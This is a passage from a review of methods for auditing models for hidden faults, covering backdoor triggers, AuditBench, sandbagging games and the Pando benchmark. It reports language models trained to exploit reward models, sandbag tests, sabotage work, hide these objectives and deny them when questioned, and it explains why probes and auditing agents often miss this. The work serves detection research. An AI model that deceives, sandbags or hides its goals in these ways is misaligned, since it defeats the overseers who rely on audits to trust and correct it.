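Another test measured whether the scores could identify the inputs that caused the unusual behaviour. Each faulty model received 40 ordinary images and 40 that brought out the fault. Overall, 54% of the results were between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. But for the six models with hidden triggers, Integrated Gradients gave an image containing the trigger a higher score than an ordinary image 94% to 99% of the time. The same method had detected only one of these models from ordinary photographs, so it depended heavily on having the trigger in the data.

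Caricatures showed nearly the reverse pattern. They detected all six models with hidden triggers using ordinary photographs, but in most layers they were poor at picking out the images with the trigger. An engineer could therefore use them to learn that something was wrong, but they wouldn't help her find out what.

Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made these tests easy. Real models differ in more than their random starting points, and three of the six hidden triggers appeared in 30% to 50% of the training data. A tool's failure on these tests is therefore more informative than its success.

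### Generating the suspicion automatically

Several newer methods try to find failures that an engineer hasn't suspected. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method that removes pieces of an image one at a time and flags the image if the important pieces lie outside a box around the object. It should detect when a model relies on a tag in the corner of an X-ray, but it would miss a misleading mark inside the box.

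Other methods start by listing cues the model might rely on. *SpurLens* (2025) uses an object detector to find possible cues in a large set of images, then estimates how much they affect a multimodal language model's answers. *UNMASK* (2026) searches a text classifier's training data for attributes that change the probability of a label, then tests whether the classifier relies on them. These methods can only find cues that are on their lists.

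*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes looking for any concept that a model connects with a class even though the two rarely appear together in unbiased images. If every available X-ray came from the same hospitals as the training data, the tag and the diagnosis would still appear together, and this method could miss the problem.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that creates altered images that change the classifier's answer, then uses a teacher's feedback on them to correct the model. The paper reports that the method outperformed alternatives on five datasets without prior knowledge of the spurious signal. These results are promising, but they measure how well the method corrects models rather than how often it detects failures.

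### Which properties predicted detection

In these experiments, people and tools were more likely to detect a failure if its cue was visible, confined to one part of the image, present in the data, and already suspected by the user. The evidence is better for some of these properties than for others.

The blur was both less noticeable and more spread out than the tag, so comparing them can't separate the effect of visibility from that of location. Elephant skin, one of the style triggers, is easy to see across a whole photograph, yet people rarely identified it from the synthesised pictures, which suggests that location matters in its own right. Visibility to people matters less if a trained network is used to interpret the explanations, as the results for random noise in 3dshapes show.

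The evidence is clearest for the trigger's presence in the data, because Integrated Gradients did much better on the same six models when the images contained the trigger. The best evidence on suspicion is the user study, which randomly varied the warning. But the warning lowered the faulty model's median rating only among people given TCAV scores.

A hospital tag is visible and confined to one corner, but the engineer doesn't suspect it. She can still improve her chances of finding the failure by collecting X-rays from many hospitals, so that her images are more likely to include the tag on X-rays of patients with and without arthritis.

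## Which hidden behaviours in language models do auditing tools find?

A language model's fault is often a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations, such as praising one company's staff or doing badly on purpose in a safety test. Researchers run auditing games to test whether people can discover such behaviours. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. Investigators who don't know what it is then try to identify it, or to pick out the affected models from a group that includes benign ones. They usually have to work out for themselves what triggers the behaviour.

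### Games with human investigators

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. For example, the model added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that reward models give this higher scores. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This shows that people can find such an objective, but four attempts on one model give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 95%. The same people also cannot play again once they know the answer.

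In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the people with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of its attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many of these agents in parallel on the same target and pooled their findings, so detection depended heavily on how the investigation was organised.

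Whether a tool finds a hidden behaviour can also depend on how researchers train the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave an openly available model the same objective as the original model, using a somewhat different training method. They then tried two black-box techniques from the original study. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other makes it continue a third-person description of its own odd behaviour. These techniques had exposed information about the reward-model flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but exposed almost nothing in the new one.

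A sparse autoencoder looked more promising because one of its features was active when the model exploited a flaw, for instance by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. But the researchers found this feature among the 20 most active on the data they had used to train the behaviour. In ordinary conversations with the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text. They didn't run an auditing game, so it isn't clear whether an investigator who didn't already know the behaviour would have noticed or understood the feature.

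*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that also penalised false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, here by scoring lower on a test than the model could. The investigators received five models, two of which sandbagged, and a small model they knew to be benign. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. For Cedar, which sandbagged on many tests, they put it at 25%, and called it "the only model that should be deployed".

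The investigators had relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying prompts that might raise the scores. Almost any model can look suspicious when judged this way. They thought one benign model was probably sandbagging, even though it was functionally a copy of the small model they already trusted. Probes for signs of deception in the models' activations pointed to Cedar on many tests. But harmless quirks in other models also set off the probes, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to change their verdict.

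In a second phase, the investigators had 80 more hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer raised Cedar's scores so much that the investigators flagged it with 96% confidence, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They had no time to try fine-tuning on the one task where the other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Benign models sometimes improved too, one by 10 points on a science test, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the investigators exaggerated their probabilities, because winning required at least 90% confidence in every sandbagger.

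Investigators did much better when the models did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the AI company Anthropic, but not to conceal the sabotage. They also included two benign models. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then read the agent's reports and some of the conversations, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

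The agent's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour that the benign models also showed. All three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone if they had been compared with the more reliable model that Anthropic had released.

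### How AuditBench compares tools

These games involved too few models to compare tools reliably. The 56 models in AuditBench are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another invents references when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

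Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Demonstration-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional AI system with the behaviour, and then played the role of that system.

At this stage, many of the models would describe their behaviour when asked. The demonstration-trained models did so on about 9% of test prompts, and the document-trained models on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate answers that don't confess. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it reduced confessions further. With 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways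 of suppressing confession, there are 56 models.

The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. By default it can only chat with the target model and set its instructions. Each of the other 12 configurations adds one of these tools:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message.
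- Text completion makes the target continue a piece of text outside any chat.
- Scaffolded versions of these three tools use another language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and return all the results.
- Petri is a separate automated auditor that tests the target in preset scenarios and gives the agent summaries of 50 conversations.
- The five white-box tools are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two forms of steering. One form steers the target towards honesty, and the other mimics the effect of a prefill that invites a confession.

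The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then submits its ten guesses. It does this 16 times for each model and configuration, or 896 runs per configuration.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
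| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Scaffolding determined whether there was a large gain or none, so a forecast that named only "text completion" would be too vague to test.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different behaviours. Petri lowered the overall rate, but it helped the agent discover that a model defers to users who are wrong, a behaviour that takes several turns of conversation to appear. The agent identified it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without. For a model that withholds help from users who might harm animals, Petri reduced the count from 60 to 37. Petri's scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, so they match few of the 14 behaviours.

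Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so these percentages measure how often the agent detects a behaviour but not how often it raises a false alarm. This matters most for behaviours that are common in chatbots. The agent reliably identified flattery through ordinary chat, but it has ten guesses, and flattery is a sensible guess about almost any chatbot. Running the agent on models without a planted behaviour would show how often it wrongly reports flattery.

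Some planted behaviours may be too weak for a tool to find. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, every Llama model showed its planted behaviour more than the untrained version did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of the AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts and exceed the untrained model's rate by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The main results come from the Llama models, which may show their behaviours more strongly, but missing a behaviour that a model barely shows should not count against a tool.

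### Results by training method

The training method affected the results as much as the choice of tool did. The table compares the average of the five white-box tools with ordinary chat.

| Behaviour instilled through | Trained against confession with | White-box tools compared with chat | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
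| Demonstrations | SFT | Within 1 point | Modest gain at most |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat |

The four groups are the same size, so the overall 58.0% for scaffolded text completion implies an average of about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. This pattern makes sense because a document-trained model learned its behaviour from ordinary text, and text completion prompts it to produce more such text. The tool may be recovering parts of the training documents, which is useful only if the fault entered the model through such documents.

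On the hardest group, the demonstration-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat. The best tool beat chat by 2.1 percentage points, or about five extra successes in 224 runs, which could easily be chance.

On average, white-box tools helped only with the easiest group, and that gain may be somewhat inflated. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the tools' settings, such as steering strength, using 12 of the 28 models trained with SFT and none of those trained with KTO, so some of the advantage on SFT models could come from this tuning. Results also varied by tool. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any group.

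An engineer who knows how a model was trained could use these results to choose a tool, but she can't assume that her model resembles one of the four groups. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like future models either, so they recommend testing tools on all of them. (Whether any planted behaviour resembles a natural one is a separate question.)

### Two behaviours, two different tools

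Sparse autoencoders made a clear difference for one model, whose answers are sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the version trained on documents and with SFT, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and found that the model's answers opposed regulation of AI in particular.

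A difference between 1 and 8 runs in 16 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from several hundred combinations of model and tool, and the model was one of the 12 they had used to tune their tools. The agent did better on this model with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. An auditor with the two scaffolded tools, which are black-box, would have gained little from a sparse autoencoder.

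Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, since it had no reason to claim that it worked for Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model has to write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained with SFT on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained with SFT on demonstrations. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

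The missing trigger may partly explain why the white-box tools failed. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles all read the target's activations on the same 50 general questions, which were not written for any one behaviour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same questions activated features about AI regulation in the other model. An engineer who knew that both behaviours depend on context could not have predicted from that which one a sparse autoencoder could reveal.

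### From evidence to diagnosis

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model received the tool's output and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would reveal it or at least lead an investigator to the right topic. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

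One problem is that the agent makes poor use of the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. In document-trained models, the agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often supplied words the target would probably have started with anyway.

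Tools can also distract the agent. It questioned the target about a third as often with Petri's summaries as with ordinary chat. In half of the runs with Petri, the agent asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. Honesty steering also distracted the agent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them. Even on the easiest group of models, the agent's success rate was 5 points lower with Petri and 11 points lower with honesty steering than with ordinary chat.

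The remaining cause is that the agent fails to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model answers impossible programming problems with code that just returns the expected results for the visible test cases. A sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this behaviour. The agent can also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries directly described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for flattery.

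The judge in the second test knew what to look for, so the result shows whether a tool could help confirm a suspicion. The agent had to discover the behaviour. Human investigators face the same difficulty, and those in Taylor and colleagues' study set aside probes that had correctly pointed to Cedar. An engineer therefore can't treat a tool's score on its own as her detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose agent was a small model, expect that the gap between the two might narrow as agents improve.

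### Redesigned tools

A poor result for one version of a tool may not apply to another version. The honesty steering in AuditBench takes its direction from a single pair of contrasting answers and adds it at every position in the text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) derived the direction from 50 scenarios in which a model either admits or hides a mistake. They also steered only at positions where the activations look dishonest. On the document-trained models, the agent's success rate was 80% to 90% with their versions, compared with about 40% with the original tool. Their versions did about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same models. They didn't report results for the demonstration-trained models, on which most tools do badly.

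In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in several hundred models, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes such models describe their own behaviour. They added these weights to the AuditBench models, which they had not used in training. The agent identified 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures predate a correction to AuditBench, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the current 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues found that faulty data taught some KTO models to write the user's reply after their own answer, so they retrained those models and repeated every experiment.

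The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%), so the agent again missed some of the evidence. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the two sandbagging models from the game by Taylor and colleagues. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable AuditBench models that don't sandbag. It didn't identify which tasks the two models underperformed on. On the replica of the model that exploits reward models, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 specific habits, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them.

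Kane and colleagues propose a test that an auditor who already suspects a behaviour can run without knowing its trigger. They fine-tune the suspect model and a normal one on a few hundred examples of the behaviour, letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. If all the weights can change, both models learn it and the difference disappears.

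This test distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check from the original Qwen model, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change. The examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the examples were dismissals of safety reviews and calls for rapid deployment. Kane and colleagues have not measured the test's detection rate or false alarm rate. An auditor would also need a separate set of examples for each behaviour she wanted to check.

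## Does a tool add anything to questioning the model?

A white-box tool may seem to uncover something hidden when plain questioning would have revealed it too. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models with 9 and 70 billion parameters to use a secret while denying that they know it. One model gives hints about a secret word such as "gold", and another tailors its advice to a user of one gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. Two white-box tools, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, helped it do better than simple baselines. Prefilling the trained model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" helped more, and this black-box method requires no access to the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best tools in AuditBench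 were also black-box.

Tools that describe activations in words have a related problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a common test of these tools. In one type of question, the tool receives the target model's activations on a text that names a country and must say what currency the country uses. One tool averaged 64% on a Llama model, and the same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. For a second model, Ministral, the tool averaged 61%, while the model given only the text and the question averaged 68%. The test therefore can't show that the tool learns anything from the activations beyond the text. In a further experiment, the tool's model had knowledge that the target lacked, and the tool's descriptions often reflected its own knowledge.

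### True, false and missing explanations

Pando separates what a tool adds from what the model's own explanations reveal. Its 720 models are versions of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. Each decides whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy, using a hidden rule that tests between one and four of the ten fields in the input. For each scenario and size of tree, Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models in each of three ways:

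- With true explanations, the model learns to follow its answer with the actual reason for it.
- With no explanations, it learns only to answer yes or no.
- With false explanations, it learns the correct answers but justifies them with a second rule that uses entirely different fields.

The researchers illustrate this with a case from the safety-policy scenario.

| | |
|---|---|
| Input (six of the ten fields) | Oversight low, logging off, risk 90, user unauthorised, complexity 85, user trust 22 |
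| Path through the hidden rule | Oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70, so the answer is yes |
| True explanation | Yes, because oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70 |
| False explanation | Yes, because the user is unauthorised, complexity is above 80 and trust is below 50 |

Both explanations fit this input and this answer, so an investigator needs other cases to find out which one is false.

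The investigator is an AI agent, GPT-5.1. It receives ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then uses that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs, and the agent's score is the share predicted correctly. To question the model, the researchers start its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens.

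### A ceiling on the gain

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The terms are:

- D is the set of inputs and answers the investigator has seen, V is the model's own explanations, and W is the tool's output.
- X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it.
- Acc\* is the highest accuracy that any way of predicting Y could achieve from X and the information in brackets.
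- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The gain can't be negative, because the investigator can ignore the tool. To find the upper limit, suppose she thinks the answer is "yes" with probability p before she sees the tool's output and q afterwards. Her best guess is the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½| before and ½ + |q − ½| after. These differ by at most |q − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, |q − p| is at most √(K/2), where K (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far her probabilities afterwards are from those before. The average of K over all cases is the conditional mutual information, I. Since an average of square roots never exceeds the square root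 of the average, the average gain is at most √(I/2).

If a tool provides 0.005 nats of information, it can raise an investigator's accuracy by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A tool reaches this limit if the investigator starts out thinking "yes" is 50% likely and the tool moves her to 55% half the time and to 45% the other half. This provides 0.005 nats and raises her accuracy from 50% to 55%. But if she starts at 70% and the tool moves her to 75% or 65%, she guesses "yes" either way, so her accuracy doesn't improve, even though the tool provides slightly more information (0.006 nats).

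The confounder is the extreme case, where the model's explanations already reveal the rule. No uncertainty about Y then remains, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve on questioning.

The bound applies to an ideal investigator, who uses all the information she has. A real investigator may overlook a pattern in the ten examples, and a tool can help by drawing attention to it without supplying new information. A measured gain therefore doesn't prove that the tool's output contained information missing from the examples and explanations.

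### Results by condition

The table gives the percentage of answers the agent predicted correctly, averaged over the three scenarios. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about 2 points either way. "Gradient" adds up the size of the plain gradient over the words in each field. RelP, or relevance patching, does the same with a modified backward pass. Circuit tracing produces a graph of the features that lead from the input to the answer.

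| Added to the ten examples | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Tree search (no AI agent) | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

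In the first column, RelP gains 6.4 points over the examples alone, but questioning gains 8.8. Questioning is therefore a confounder, and researchers who left it out would have credited RelP with a gain they could have got more easily by questioning the model.

When explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based tools improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve it. False explanations lowered the agent's accuracy by 1.9 points compared with having only the examples. The agent that read them also included the false rule's fields in its own rule more often than expected by chance.

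No agent in the table received both the model's explanations and a tool's output, so these comparisons don't quite measure what the bound describes. The researchers also had an AI system spend about 25 hours looking for a better agent, and the agent it produced combined RelP with questioning. That agent beat RelP alone by 1 to 2 points, but they tested it only on models with missing or false explanations, so we don't know whether RelP adds anything to a true explanation.

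Tree search, in the last row of the table, also complicates the case for RelP. This program generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. It doesn't use the model's internals, yet it nearly matched RelP when explanations were false and came within about 3 points otherwise. It has an unfair advantage because it was built on the knowledge that the rule is a small tree. Still, its success means that the ten examples contained information that GPT-5.1 didn't use, and some of RelP's gain may come from helping the agent use it.

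RelP has a clearer advantage at identifying which fields matter than at predicting answers. For models with four-field trees and no explanations, 81% of the fields that the agent named with RelP were in the rule, compared with 50% without a tool. The agent found 46% of the rule's fields with RelP and 28% without a tool. Its accuracy at predicting answers rose only from 57% to 61%, because prediction also requires knowing the thresholds and how the fields combine. An engineer who wants to know whether a model uses a hospital tag would care more about finding the field than about predicting answers.

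### What the tools respond to

Zhong and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing what a model represents from what it uses to decide. A model that reads a description of a car represents the car's colour, price and condition whether or not they affect the answer. A tool that reports what a model represents will therefore give much the same output for models with different decision rules.

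They tested this on 80 of the car models. With each tool, they scored five two-valued fields, such as colour. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field it was, what value it had, and whether it was in the model's rule.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | In the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |
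| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

One of the models answers "yes" only for used cars. On a used BMW, RelP scored the car's condition highest, at 7.9, followed by price at 6.8. A sparse autoencoder listed features for the BMW brand, particular car models and the condition of items. The condition feature is relevant to the correct diagnosis, but it would also be active in a model that ignored condition, so the agent had no reason to prefer it to the others.

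If a model ignores colour, changing the colour slightly has little effect on its answer, so the gradient for colour is small. The theorems on attribution suggest why gradients are better at finding the fields a model uses than at finding its thresholds, since a gradient describes only small changes around one input.

The explanation fits the logit lens well but doesn't cover every sparse autoencoder result. When the researchers ranked features by gradient, neither the field, its value nor its role in the rule explained the scores. Those features' descriptions rarely mentioned anything about cars. A field's score depended on whether a feature's description named the field, so the autoencoder may have contained relevant features with unhelpful descriptions. The researchers also used autoencoders trained on the original Gemma, not the fine-tuned models.

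### Small models and simple rules

Zhong and colleagues trust their negative results more than their positive ones, and there is good reason to discount the positive ones. Each field in Pando corresponds to particular words in the input, which makes it easy to add up gradients by field, but a tendency to flatter users doesn't correspond to particular words.

In Pando, the investigator also can't choose her own inputs. The researchers determined which fields a model uses by changing one field at a time, up to 10,000 times, and checking whether the answer changed. This is a black-box test, and anyone with enough access to compute gradients can run it too. RelP's advantage over the examples alone was largest, at about 10 points, when the agent had only three examples. An engineer who can generate as many examples as she likes may not need RelP if she can list the features to vary.

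The researchers argue that if a tool fails in such a simple setting, it is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is plausible for hidden decision rules but less so for other failure classes. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders did help in the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, where the target was a secret word or fact. If these tools mainly reveal what a model represents, they should be better at finding a fact the model conceals than a rule it follows.

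The training method may also have put some tools at a disadvantage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of the car models without explanations and found that they had lost about 14% of the original model's chat-quality score. They then retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and chat ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that Pando somewhat underestimates the logit lens.

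Wang and colleagues found two other weaknesses in Pando. Ten of the 20 two-field rules they examined depended on only one field, because both branches of a test can lead to the same answer. The agent's conclusions also varied from run to run. On one model with a three-field tree, five runs with RelP produced five different rules, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. Averages over hundreds of models vary much less, but an engineer usually has one model to diagnose.

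Larger models may be better at explaining themselves. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to give particular weights to the features of a choice, without ever seeing those weights stated. When asked, the models reported weights that correlated with the true ones at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with close to zero before this training. Pando's small models, which were trained to output only "yes" or "no", explained little. Questioning could therefore be harder for a tool to beat on large models, unless they have learned to conceal their reasons.

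Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison that Pando lacks: they gave tools to an agent that could already question the model and read its reasoning. They trained 163 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. Without tools, the agent did better on models that mentioned their bias more often in their reasoning. Models with the race bias mentioned it in 79% of biased answers, and those with the age bias in only 9%. All three white-box tools (honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and a relative of the logit lens) helped with the race bias, which the agent already diagnosed best without them. On the age bias, where the agent most needed help, honesty steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

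## Do results on planted failures carry over to natural ones?

Nearly all the detection rates for language models come from behaviours that researchers planted. An engineer needs the rate for faults that arise by accident, and that rate could be higher or lower. Planting a fault may leave traces that make it unusually easy to find. It may also damage the model, or instil the fault so weakly that there is little to find.

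### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on data that is almost entirely about that behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this leaves a trace of the data's subject in the model's activations, even when the model reads unrelated text.

To find the trace, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 passages and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. For each position j they computed

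d_j = average over passages of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j)

The effects of particular passages tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves a constant shift. The researchers then translated this shift into words using two related tools. The logit lens does this directly, while Patchscope inserts the shift into a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model's next word is its best rendering of the shift. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the shift to its activations while it answered ordinary requests.

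One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and the others gave harmful advice, showed a preference for cats or concealed a word. An AI agent tried to work out what each model had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models when it had the traces and could ask five questions, but for only 39% when it could ask 50 questions without the traces. It was less successful with details, earning one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models with the traces and 1% without.

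The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the model's loss on all of them. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along d with the original model's value:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = ddᵀ / ‖d‖²

This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text it lowered the loss in two of the three, as expected from overfitting. In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction was disruptive, so the result for that model is unclear.

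Broad training on varied conversations left little or no trace. A tool can therefore do well on a model organism by detecting the subject of its narrow training, but a fault acquired in broad training may leave no similar trace. Black-box tools can have a comparable advantage, as text completion probably did on AuditBench's document-trained models.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one ordinary passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. But mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in a small Llama model, so the planted fault may look more realistic partly because it is weaker.

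### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

If tools respond to marks left by training, their scores should depend on the training method even when the behaviour stays the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context.

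They planted these in two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They trained versions on demonstrations, on invented documents, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. They used each kind of data with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh, called "integrated", they repeated a stage of OLMo's original training with part of the data altered to favour the behaviour. This comes closest to how a natural fault would arise, as one tendency among many that a model acquires in ordinary training.

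A model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to diagnose for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often. On new prompts, the rates for nearly all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate. AuditBench does not match its models in this way, so some of the differences between its training methods may only reflect stronger or weaker behaviour.

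The suite contains 61 such models. The researchers examined them with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for changes in representation between layers. They left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because these gave too little signal. For most combinations of behaviour and tool, some versions were far easier to diagnose than others. The ranking of training methods also varied with the behaviour, tool and base model. The most consistent result was that activation oracles and steering did poorly on the integrated versions.

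The researchers also trained 96 "students" by distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, and all but a few showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers did. The table shows how accurately an investigator named the behaviour from an activation oracle's answers.

| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all methods | 41.1% |
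| Directly trained, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
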